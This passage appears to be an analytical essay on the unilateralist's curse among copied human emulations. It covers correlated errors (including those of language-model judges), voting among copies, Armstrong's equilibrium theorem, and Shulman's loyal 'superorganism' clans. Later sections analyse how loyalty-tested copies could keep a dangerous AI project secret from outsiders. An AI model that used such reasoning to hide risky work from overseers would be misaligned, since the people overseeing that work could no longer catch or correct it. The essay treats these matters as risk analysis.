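Nobody can measure r for emulations, but psychologists have measured how closely one person's repeated judgements agree. The largest such study is probably *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018). It used almost 1.2 million guesses, collected over three years, from visitors to Dutch casinos who competed for a €100,000 prize by estimating how many objects were in a large container. Many guessed more than once. The researchers divided each error into a bias common to all players, a bias particular to the individual player, and noise that differed from guess to guess. The variance of the individual biases was about twice that of the noise, which corresponds to an r of about two-thirds.

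The correlation also depended on the time between guesses. It was above 0.8 when people entered two guesses at once, and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. Even a correlation of 0.8 would make the chance that someone builds unsafe AI greater than 99.9% in the example above.

Those figures may be too low for expert copies, because a player with several entries has a reason to vary them, and most players presumably knew little about counting objects in a glass. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Untrained people gave varied answers, so averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people became much more accurate and so consistent that averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though averaging across different people still did. Copies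 of a trained engineer might therefore agree closely on familiar problems. But nobody can practise on a series of AI catastrophes and learn from the results, so the decision that matters here is more like the untrained case.

A person's willingness to take risks is also only partly stable. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk-taking from about 579,000 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged 0.61 when people described their own attitude to risk, but 0.25 when they made choices in tasks such as lotteries. Some of that randomness comes from crude tests rather than changeable people. Still, starting a project is a choice, and the evidence gives no reason to expect the same person to make the same risky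 choice every time.

AI systems offer a rough parallel, since developers can already copy them. Li and Hai gave 28 language models yes-or-no questions about facts, mathematics and computer code. When they asked one model the same question again with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, although the mean was 0.84. Models from different families averaged about 0.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* the comparison is between models that have diverged further. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of only 0.36–0.39 for two AI judges that differed in nothing but the random seed used in training, against an average of 0.24 for different models. (Li and Hai estimate the correlation of underlying inclinations, which can be higher than that of the resulting right and wrong answers, so the two sets of figures are not directly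 comparable.)

Freshly started copies of an emulation are like the model that answers twice. Copies that have lived apart for years have no close equivalent, but they would have started as the same complete adult mind, unlike two separately trained models. A reasonable guess is that copies started from the same saved state and given the same evidence could have an r of 0.99 or more, while copies with months of separate experience could fall well below 0.9. Frequent resets might keep them more alike. Copies working on different parts of a project would also see different evidence, so their judgements would diverge even if their characters had not changed.

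### When a whole clan makes the same mistake

Similar copies are less likely to produce a lone builder, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, an average of about 32,000 copies misjudge the project whatever the correlation, r, which changes only how those misjudgments are distributed. If the copies are independent, roughly 32,000 of them, scattered through the population, always misjudge it. If they are identical, there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that an entire clan of 3.3 million does.

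Under the formula, one builder is as bad as 3.3 million, because all that matters is whether anyone acts. In practice, a clan would be much more dangerous. It could pay for a large training run, which a single emulation on subsistence wages could not. A lone dissenter would also have to hide from relatives who disapproved. In a clan that shared the error, the engineers, accountants and security staff would all think the project was safe.

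Asking another copy for a second opinion would not help much. Li and Hai derive a limit on what a majority vote can achieve when members' errors are correlated. If one copy is right 80% of the time and the correlation r is 0.9, a vote among an unlimited number of copies would be wrong 19% of the time, compared with 20% for a single copy. With a correlation this high, copies can do little to correct each other, but one copy in a large clan could still break away.

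Kohli found the same weakness in AI models. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

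Agreement inside a clan would therefore be weak evidence that a project was safe, but it could easily look like strong evidence. Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the votes cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Their calculations also suggest that near-constant agreement is a warning sign, because twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will split, with at least two on each side, in about 61% of cases. If a clan's members hardly ever disagree about hard questions, the most likely explanation is that they are copies.

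Different clans could share mistakes too. The typical guess in the Dutch casinos was 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, so unrelated people tended to be wrong in the same direction each year. Emulated engineers would read the same research and might trust the same flawed safety test. The calculation above treats the 300 clans as independent. If their errors were correlated, they would act like a smaller number of independent clans, which would lower the chance that any went ahead but raise the chance that many did so together.

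### What the model assumes

The basic formula assumes that everyone means well. Bostrom and colleagues note in the earlier version of their paper that self-interested builders may also go ahead because a project benefits them while harming everyone else, or because they overestimate even the private benefit. In a world of emulations, a clan that expected to control the resulting AI might accept a risk that nobody else would, and one such clan could matter more than any number of honest errors.

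In the model, all actors are also equally good at judging a project and equally able to build it. Differences in judgement raise the risk. Suppose that 99% of actors have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% have errors twice as large. For a project with a value of −4, that 1% would include about seven times as many mistaken builders as the other 99%. Differences in resources lower the risk, because fewer actors can build. If only a few hundred could pay for a project, as the estimates of available computing suggested, N should be a few hundred. With 630 independent actors the risk would be about 2%, however many billions of poorer emulations there were.

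Another assumption is that the project is equally harmful whoever carries it out. A skilled and cautious clan might build a safe AI where a careless one would not, so V* could be positive for some actors and negative for others. Using a single value for everyone is more accurate if no one yet knows how to make such an AI safe.

The calculation covers one decision, but clans could reconsider the project later. If 300 identical clans did so every year, judging it afresh each time, a risk of 0.95% a year would become 61% over a century. Their judgements would not be entirely fresh, since a clan that had rejected the project would probably reject it again on the same evidence. But new evidence and cheaper hardware would give it reasons to reconsider, and emulations running at a thousand times human speed could do so very often.

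The model also assumes that actors don't learn from each other and that they take their own estimates at face value. But a failed or intercepted attempt might alert other clans to the danger, and actors who knew about the unilateralist's curse could correct for it by distrusting their own optimism.

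## Whether rational emulations would hold back without being told to

An actor that wants to start a risky project can take other people's opinions into account even if it cannot consult anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should imagine that everyone else has considered the project and held back, and ask whether the project still looks good. Usually it will look worse, because the others probably had discouraging evidence. If emulations reasoned this way, some would abandon dangerous projects without any law or inspector to stop them.

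### How much caution to add

Bostrom and colleagues take this correction from auctions, where rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Similarly, a would-be builder should estimate a project's value by assuming that its own first estimate is the highest. The earlier version of the paper expresses this with Bayes' rule, P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) P(V*) / P(win), where "win" means being the actor whose choice determines the outcome.

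Each actor can set a threshold and go ahead only if its evidence exceeds it. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's evidence contains a random error of the same typical size. A single actor should go ahead whenever the evidence is positive. Two actors should each wait for evidence above 0.54, and four should wait for evidence above 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that anyone starts the project from 50% to 9%. The higher threshold also makes them miss some good projects. If the true value is +1, the chance that nobody acts rises from less than 0.1% to 6%.

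Extending the paper's example to larger groups with the same equation gives thresholds of about 2.9 for 300 independent actors and 6.1 for a billion. A billion actors who all used the right threshold would do very well. A project worth −1 would have less than a 0.1% chance of being built, while a project worth +1 would almost certainly be built, because at least one actor's evidence would be favorable enough to pass the threshold.

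However, the emulations would need to know how many independent judgements the population contained, which copies make hard to tell. If a billion independent actors used the threshold meant for 300, roughly 50,000 of them would start the project worth −1. Three hundred clans of identical copies using the threshold meant for a billion would together have only a 0.6% chance of starting a project worth +2. The calculation also relies on errors following a bell curve, which expert errors often do not.

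### Armstrong's theorem

Caution of this kind would not last if each actor did better by abandoning it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that identical actors gain nothing by doing so. He assumed that they all want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. A strategy sets how likely an actor is to go ahead after each possible observation, and identical actors all arrive at the same one. Under these assumptions, the best strategy they can share is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single actor can improve the outcome by switching to another strategy alone.

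The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that everyone follows the best shared strategy, but that one actor could improve the expected outcome by an amount G if it switched alone.
2. If that actor switched only with some small probability e, the expected improvement would be eG, because nobody else's behaviour would have changed.
3. Now let all n actors switch with probability e, independently of one another. The chance that exactly one switches is about ne, and the improvement is G whichever one it is, since the actors are interchangeable. The chance that two or more switch together is proportional to e², which is negligible if e is small enough.
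4. The group as a whole would therefore gain about neG from a slight change to its shared strategy. But it was already using the best one, so no such gain is possible, and G cannot be positive.

For example, with ten actors and an e of one in a million, the chance that exactly one actor switches is about ten in a million, and the chance that two or more switch together is only about 45 in a trillion.

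In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues use much the same argument for a far wider class of games in which all players want the same outcome. They mention copies of software as one reason to expect players to share a strategy.

By the theorem, a copy that wants what its relatives want gains nothing by cheating, unlike a person who overfishes or pollutes while others hold back. The theorem also applies when the actors' evidence is correlated, as it would be within a clan.

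### Why copies fit the theorem, and where they stop

Human beings are never identical in Armstrong's sense, but freshly started copies nearly are, so each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion from the same facts. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) calls this reasoning "co-action". Each player assumes that others in the same position will choose as it does, and so picks whatever would be best if everyone picked it. Copies have much better reason than strangers to assume this about one another. Co-action also helps players coordinate when they cannot talk, because a game can have several Nash equilibria, and players may aim for different ones, but the co-action solution is unique.

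An emulation could also choose its rule before anyone copied it. Emmons and colleagues point out that players count as interchangeable if they choose their plans before learning which position each will have, even when the positions are very different. An emulated engineer, for example, could decide in advance what any future copy should do, whether that copy later ran a data centre or checked code.

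Choosing in advance would also let copies take different roles, which Armstrong notes would probably help them do better still. For example, they might agree that only the first copy may ever decide to start such a project. This would work until someone stole the first copy's saved state and ran it elsewhere, since the stolen copy would also remember being the first.

The fit worsens as copies live apart and their aims diverge. Emmons and colleagues prove that if players' payoffs differ by at most a small amount ε, no player can gain more than kε by changing strategy alone, where k depends on the game. Slight disagreements within a clan should therefore create only slight temptations to deviate, unless k is large. Members of different clans might disagree much more.

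Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because they can exist even among perfect copies. The theorem concerns the strategy that is best given what the actors believe. If a whole clan starts out too optimistic about AI, its best shared strategy by those beliefs may be to build an AI, and no member will see a reason to object. A copy with doubts also learns very little from the other members' silence if they have all seen the same evidence. A copy trying to correct its optimism should mainly consider what other clans have decided.

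### Fifteen actors with imperfect impressions

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adapts a 1998 model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to actors who each have only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of the project. Suppose there are 15 actors, each one's impression is right 75% of the time, and the project is equally likely to be good or harmful. They all want to go ahead only if the chance that it is good exceeds 50%. If everyone followed their own impression, a harmful project would have a 98.7% chance of being started.

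Suppose an actor has a favourable impression and expects the others to act on their own impressions. Its choice matters only if the other 14 all had unfavourable impressions, and in that case the chance that the project is good is about 1 in 1.6 million, so it should hold back. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever act, and the others' inaction would be no evidence of what they had seen. The actor's own impression would again be its best guide, so it should go ahead.

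The way out is for actors with favourable impressions (the optimists) to go ahead only some of the time. Let a be the probability that an optimist acts. Another actor's silence is more likely if the project is harmful than if it is good, by a factor of (1 − 0.25a)/(1 − 0.75a). An optimist's own impression favours the project by three to one. The two considerations balance when

[(1 − 0.25a)/(1 − 0.75a)]^14 = 3,

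which gives a = 14.5%. If the project is harmful, each actor has a 25% chance of being an optimist and so a 3.6% chance of acting. The chance that at least one of the 15 acts is then 1 − (1 − 0.036)^15, or about 43%. If the project is good, the chance that nobody starts it is about 18%. For very large groups the two figures settle at about 42% and 19%, so a billion actors of this kind would be no more dangerous than fifteen.

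This is much better than 98.7%, but still poor. Averaged over good and harmful projects, the group makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. One member deciding for everybody would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote only 1.7%. Fifteen perfectly rational actors who cannot talk to each other would therefore do better to let one of them decide, as Armstrong's remark about roles suggests.

The balance is also fragile. If one optimist stopped randomising and always went ahead, the group's error rate would stay the same, so that actor would have no reason to return to the rule. If two did, the rate would rise from 30% to 33%. Emmons and colleagues prove that shared strategies of this kind are generally unstable when several players can change at once. The best shared strategy had this weakness in 36% to 60% of the games they tested with randomly chosen payoffs, depending on the size of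 the game.

### When the stakes are high enough, nobody acts

The 50% threshold is appropriate only if a harmful project is no worse than a missed opportunity. If the harm is three times as bad, actors should be 75% sure that a project isn't harmful before starting it, and if it is a hundred times as bad, they should be 99% sure. In a very large group whose impressions are 75% accurate, the chance that somebody starts a harmful project falls from 42% at a threshold of 50% to 29% at 60%, 12% at 70% and zero at 75%.

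From that point on, there is an equilibrium in which nobody acts. An optimist learns nothing from the others' inaction, because they would hold back whatever they had seen. Its own impression makes the project only 75% likely to be good, which is not enough to justify acting. This is reassuring when a project might kill everyone, since careful actors with weak evidence would all hold back even if there were a billion of them.

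The result depends on everyone's evidence being weaker than the threshold and on everyone knowing this. A team that had worked on a design for subjective decades might well feel 99.9% sure. The model leaves out actors who are more certain than their evidence justifies, and they are the most likely to build.

### Whether people reason this way

Emulations would begin with human habits of thought, and experiments suggest that most people do not make the correction. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. People often acted when their own information made a step look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced excessive action when only a few people could act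 and they knew the stakes were high, but in general people acted alone too often.

A simulation by Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, roughly estimates how far people in one of these experiments departed from the ideal. A group opens box A unless any member insists on box B, and only one box contains a reward. In Baldava's approximation of the data, people insisted on box B when they were about 76% sure in a group of three and about 77% sure in a group of forty, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to 96%. People were therefore cautious enough for a very small group but hardly became more cautious as the group grew, which is a bad sign for a population of billions.

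The difficulty may lie in reasoning about events that have not happened. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, model players who neglect information from hypothetical events but learn from events they observe. To make the correction, an actor has to imagine that everyone else has refused. If clans published their refusals, would-be builders could observe them instead. But less careful clans would also learn from the announcements which projects were worth investigating.

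Some evidence is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research in which firms bidding in federal auctions corrected very well for the winner's curse, and in which individual jurors responded to the logic of unanimous verdicts. But bidders get far more practice than anyone building a dangerous AI could. Emulation has one advantage over ordinary teaching, since someone who had thoroughly learned the correction could pass it on to every later copy.

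### The principle of conformity

For actors who cannot do the mathematics, Bostrom and colleagues propose a more general rule, the principle of conformity. Under this rule, anyone who acts for the common good and could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The first is collective deliberation, in which actors share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an invented example of ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult case 10% of the time. If internal and outside reviewers cut the error rate to 3%, the chance that none of the organisations makes the mistake rises from about 35% to 74%. For a clan, the outside reviewers would have to come from another clan. Deliberation is least likely among the most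 worrying actors. A group that is building AI in secret cannot ask strangers for advice, and sharing a detailed account of its design might help others build the same AI.

The second approach, which Bostrom and colleagues call meta-rationality, includes the threshold correction and draws on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and all know each other's conclusions. Critics doubt that real people ever start from the same beliefs. Newly made copies do, so they should find it unusually easy to agree, though they could still be wrong.

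Under the third approach, moral deference, actors may believe what they like but let someone else decide; in the paper's words, they "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any way of choosing the decider removes the bias towards action, even the paper's deliberately silly example of allowing only the tallest person able to act to do so. More realistically, actors could defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or go ahead only if they think such a vote would pass.

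Scientists have sometimes deferred in this way. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But the microbiologists knew of one another and worked in the open. National laws also leave a gap, because the most optimistic country can permit what the others forbid. Emulations could easily exploit that gap, since they could move to another country just by renting computers there.

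### Voting among copies

A majority vote works very well for fifteen independent actors, but copies would weaken it in two ways.

Copied minds share their errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, they would all be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between their underlying judgements, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. The correlated panels also disagreed less. They split as often as 9.4 independent advisers would at a correlation of 0.2, and as often as 6.6 would at 0.5. Extending the calculation to a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for copies that have recently separated, gives a panel that is unanimously wrong on about 13% of questions, with roughly a fifth of its unanimous verdicts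 mistaken.

Adding voters or weighting their votes differently does little to help. Kohli calculates that, on one set of questions, a panel of current AI models could never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many similar models joined. Established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

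The other weakness is that, if every emulation has one vote, a clan can gain votes by making more copies of itself. These copies need not be expensive if they run slowly. On Hanson's estimates, a billion copies running at a millionth of human speed would cost about as much as a thousand running at human speed, ignoring storage costs. The slow copies would think too slowly to follow the debate, but their votes would already be decided.

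Giving each clan one vote would remove the incentive to make copies. It would also replace a billion correlated votes with a few hundred that were closer to independent. But someone would have to decide what counted as a separate clan, and a large clan could gain by splitting into several that claimed to disagree. Clans can also share opinions without sharing an ancestor. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their views on some topic from one guru, so that the guru's single judgement wins every vote on it.

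Another question is who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among people able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who once judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. In a world of emulations, the clans with enough hardware for a dangerous training run might be the ones that had always wanted to do it. Giving a vote to everyone the project would affect seems fairer, but the vote-manufacturing problem is then at its worst.

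### The case for mavericks

Critics object that people who ignored the majority have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people enough, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

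Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection themselves with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. One reply is that a fairer vote would have included the public. Another is that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the unilateralist's curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far. If past societies were far too deferential, a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so deference may no longer be a reason to excuse that bias.

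*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a better way to tell when the curse matters. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch the dangerous ones. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think will fail. Such optimism is acceptable when society can find and correct mistakes. The curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated activities and for new technologies, and Armstrong places future AI in all three groups.

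The historical examples are therefore weak evidence about private attempts to build a powerful AI. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands for nothing. The critic accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but thinks that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. It is doubtful that people already understand the dangers of AI, since experts disagree about how large they are, but the claim about well-meaning individuals is more convincing.

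### Builders who want something else

All these corrections assume that everyone wants the same outcome. An actor who wants to profit from an AI may even be more willing to proceed after learning that nobody else plans to, because it would have no competitors.

Rivalry undermines an earlier step in the reasoning. An altruistic actor can ignore the cases in which somebody else goes ahead, because its own choice then makes no difference, but for an actor in a race those cases matter most. If a rival is going to build an AI anyway, it may be much better to build one first, so a clan has a reason to start if it even suspects a rival of planning to build. Two clans could both build an AI even if both would prefer that nobody did. The evidence that makes others hold back may attract malicious actors.

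Restraint by everyone else does little to offset actors who follow their own estimates. With twenty such actors deciding independently, there would still be a 97% chance that at least one started a project worth −1, even if a billion emulations around them all held back perfectly.

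## Whether loyalty within a copy clan would restrain its members

An emulation that ignores every argument for restraint might still listen to its own copies. A clan could encourage this by choosing members who care more about the clan than about themselves. Shulman describes how such clans, which he calls superorganisms, might do this and why it would give them a competitive advantage.

### How to produce a loyal copy

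A saved mind keeps the motives it had when someone saved it, and every copy starts with those motives. Shulman builds his method on this fact. A clan that wanted reliable members could proceed as follows:

1. Save the state of a member who seems devoted to the clan's aims.
2. Start many copies from that state and examine them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software.
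3. If they pass, start as many workers as the clan needs from the same state.
4. Let each worker run for a short time, then reset it before its experiences can change its values.

A clan can test its members more thoroughly than employers today can test anyone. A human applicant who has refused one fake bribe will be on guard for the next, but a clan can delete each copy after its trial and offer the bribe to a fresh copy that has never seen one. If 3,000 fresh copies in a row refused, the clan could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would accept under the same conditions. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. A copy that met an unusual temptation would then suspect a test and be especially loyal.

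The tests cover only the situations the testers think of, and the testers may be copies of the same person, with the same blind spots. They also measure loyalty to the clan's aims, whatever those are. Shulman recognises that a government could use such copies to protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

### Why a copy might accept deletion

The method needs people who do not mind ending after a short period of work. Shulman appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is a relation between mental states, which he called Relation R, and not personal identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering yesterday or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of them. On this view, a copy that faces deletion in the evening loses little if the clan starts another from the state it saved that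 morning. The replacement will have the same character and plans, and all the same memories except that day's.

Philosophers disagree about much simpler cases. Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. According to a blog post called *Who Are You?*, 36% of 931 philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death, but they had asked a broader group and counted the answers differently, so opinion may not have changed. In 2020 they also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and 27% chose survival and 54% chose death.

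*You Survive Teletransportation* defends the minority view by arguing that our bodies probably replace virtually all their atoms every few years, and that it should not matter whether this happens slowly or all at once. This argument would reassure an emulation moving to a new computer. It would be less reassuring to one about to be reset, because the replacement does not continue from the copy that ends. The two are more like siblings who share a past up to that morning, and Shulman acknowledges that the survey question does not cover siblings.

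Still, nearly all emulations could hold a view that most philosophers reject. People who believed that scanning would kill them would be less likely to volunteer, and employers would make the most copies of those who accepted deletion most easily. Shulman adds that a copy could consent to deletion without holding any special view of identity. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

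Even a selfish person has a reason to raise unselfish copies. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C. She cares equally about both, so she does best if each of them also cares equally about both. She would therefore want to train them to do so before they parted.

### Why competition would favour loyal clans

Shulman expects the market to spread superorganisms even if few people set out to create one. With wages close to the cost of hardware, a modest productivity advantage would determine which emulations could afford to exist. Members who accept deletion would give a clan that advantage. The clan could start every short task with a rested worker. It could also experiment by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. It could even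 test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse to take part in such experiments.

Small advantages would compound quickly. For example, if loyal clans began as 1% of the population and grew 5% more than the others each month, they would make up half of it in just under eight years.

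Governments could forbid these practices. But in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon become far richer and stronger than its neighbours. Shulman thinks other countries might then drop their bans, or the less regulated country might impose its values by force. He expects superorganisms to dominate unless a singleton can control the competition.

Nothing in this process selects for caution about AI. Competition rewards loyalty because loyal workers produce more, whatever the clan does with the profits.

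### Hanson's reply

Hanson disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He begins by observing that both species and human organisations share values well on small scales and much less well on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a family do, and a team shares them more than a nation does. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that any part of a large mind can easily store. But values may be mixed up with everything else a mind learns. If so, copies that adapted to different jobs would also come to want different things, and the differences could be hard to find and remove.

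Resets would stop this drift, but Hanson thinks they would greatly reduce innovation. Copies with different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that kept returning to a single saved state would have to rely on an all-rounder, who might do each job much worse than a specialist. Genes and culture have already shaped people to work in close teams, so selecting for even greater loyalty would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

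Hanson also argues that agents who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. He thinks clans could easily get most of Shulman's gains through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree, before anyone copied it, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The clan would need people who accepted such a deal peacefully, and they would be much easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort. Hanson concludes that groups with shared values would at most become somewhat larger than they are now, but not as large as a civilisation.

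These objections are much stronger against a united clan of millions than against a secret project. Hanson accepts that workers all copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate on values more easily. A project with a thousand staff is no larger than many ordinary firms, so it could benefit from loyalty even if he is right about larger groups.

His point about learning is more of an obstacle to such a project, because a copy that forgets each day's work cannot do AI research for long. Shulman proposes saving a new state after a copy has learned something, but the loyalty of that state would be untested. The clan would have to repeat its tests after each stage or trust the copies that understood the project best, whose loyalty might be the least certain because their values could have drifted over subjective years.

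Contracts would not fill this gap. They could make a copy stop on time or forbid it to talk, but a copy that worked for pay would keep its own opinion about whether the AI was safe. If Hanson is right that clans would rely mainly on contracts, they would have more trouble both controlling reckless members and keeping dangerous projects secret.

### Evidence from identical twins

Nobody can yet study loyalty between copies, but identical twins are a partial substitute. Twins share genes but not memories, so newly made copies, which start with the same memories, should be much more alike. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins.

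Identical twins seem to cooperate unusually well. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. The results supported the prediction that closer relatives would cooperate more, and twin type was linked to both how often and how consistently pairs cooperated.

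Identical twins also find it easier to agree without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions twice, once for themselves and once while trying to match their partner's answers. The 53 identical pairs agreed significantly more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. *Meeting of minds* reports the same advantage for 43 identical pairs over 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. This ability would matter for a clan whose members need to act together without sending messages that outsiders could intercept.

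Loyalty may not require a shared life. Segal (2017), in *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, describes a Minnesota study of 137 pairs of twins raised apart, including 81 identical pairs. About 80% of the identical twins felt closer to or more familiar with their twin than they would with a best friend. Only 20–30% of the separated twins felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had known since childhood. Segal thinks people feel drawn to a twin because they notice how alike they are. If so, a copy might quickly become attached to another copy it had never met.

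However, twins who feel close do not necessarily make the same choices. In the first experiment in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015), each player received 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among four anonymous players. Each point contributed therefore returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Across 98 identical pairs, the correlation between twins' contributions was 0.05 when they did not know what the others had given, and highest, at 0.21, when they were told that the others had given generously.

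A single choice is a noisy measure of character, which keeps such correlations low. Genes also seem to matter more in some other games. Hiraishi and colleagues cite a study that estimated that genetic differences explained 42% of the variation in people's responses to an ultimatum game, a test of fairness. But their own results suggest that genes alone do little to make people act alike when they must choose between their own interests and a group's. If copies acted alike in such choices, it would have to be mostly because of shared memories and habits, which begin to diverge as soon as the copies separate.

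Experience can also lead people with the same temperament to opposite loyalties. Segal describes the identical twins Jack and Oskar, whose parents separated when the boys were six months old. Jack grew up Jewish in British-controlled Trinidad, and Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany, where he took part in the Hitler Youth. Jack, afraid that people would discover his German roots, became very pro-British, while Oskar, afraid that they would discover his Jewish roots, became very pro-German. When they first met as adults, at 20, they parted with no intention of seeing each other again. Later tests showed that they had similar abilities and personalities, and each came to realise that he would have held the other's views if they had swapped places.

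Copies would separate as adults with settled opinions, so they would probably diverge less than Jack and Oskar did. But they might spend years working closely with members of other clans. Hanson expects most emulations to feel so secure in their clan identity that they put more energy into identifying with their job and team. Newly copied teams would also quickly develop their own cultures. An engineer might therefore side with teammates against the clan.

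### When the clan opposes the project

A loyal member who wanted to build a dangerous AI might give up the idea if the clan disapproved. In the earlier example of 300 clans with a correlation of 0.9, the chance that somebody would start a project worth −4 was 84%. If every copy deferred to its clan's average judgement, the private errors would cancel out, and the chance would fall to about 0.4%.

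But almost every copy would have to defer. If just 0.03% followed their own judgement, each clan of 3.3 million would contain about a thousand such copies, and the risk would climb back to about 24%. A clan could test 3,000 copies, find none that did this, and still be unable to rule out a rate that high.

Some members might disobey out of loyalty. A copy convinced that an AI would serve the clan's aims might build one in secret and expect its relatives to be grateful later. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that the crucial value is devotion to the group's needs as a particular chain of command defines them. Members who all put the individual first would share a value but still make a poor superorganism. Training members to obey would prevent well-meant rebellion but would also let a few leaders decide whether to build an AI, and nobody would resist their mistakes.

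Most clan members who tried to build an AI alone could not afford to train it, so loyalty would mainly restrain those who controlled the clan's money or could steal computing power.

### When the clan wants to build

Loyalty makes matters worse if the clan favours the project. Suppose a thousand people work on it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to outsiders. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are copies that all decide alike, that chance is 99%.

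Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. The illustrative figures below divide each worker's inclination to report into a shared part and a private part, as in the earlier calculation.

| Correlation between workers | Chance that nobody reports the project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | about 52% |
| 0.9 | about 91% |
| 0.99 | about 98% |
| 1 | 99% |

Moderate similarity between copies would therefore be enough to make secrecy possible, even though copies had to be almost identical to prevent lone builders. This is partly because secrecy depends on the most troubled of a thousand workers, while preventing lone builders depends on the most optimistic of millions of clan members. The figures may also understate the chance of secrecy, because the workers would be copies of someone who had approved the project, and a person with serious doubts would have been less likely to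 start it.

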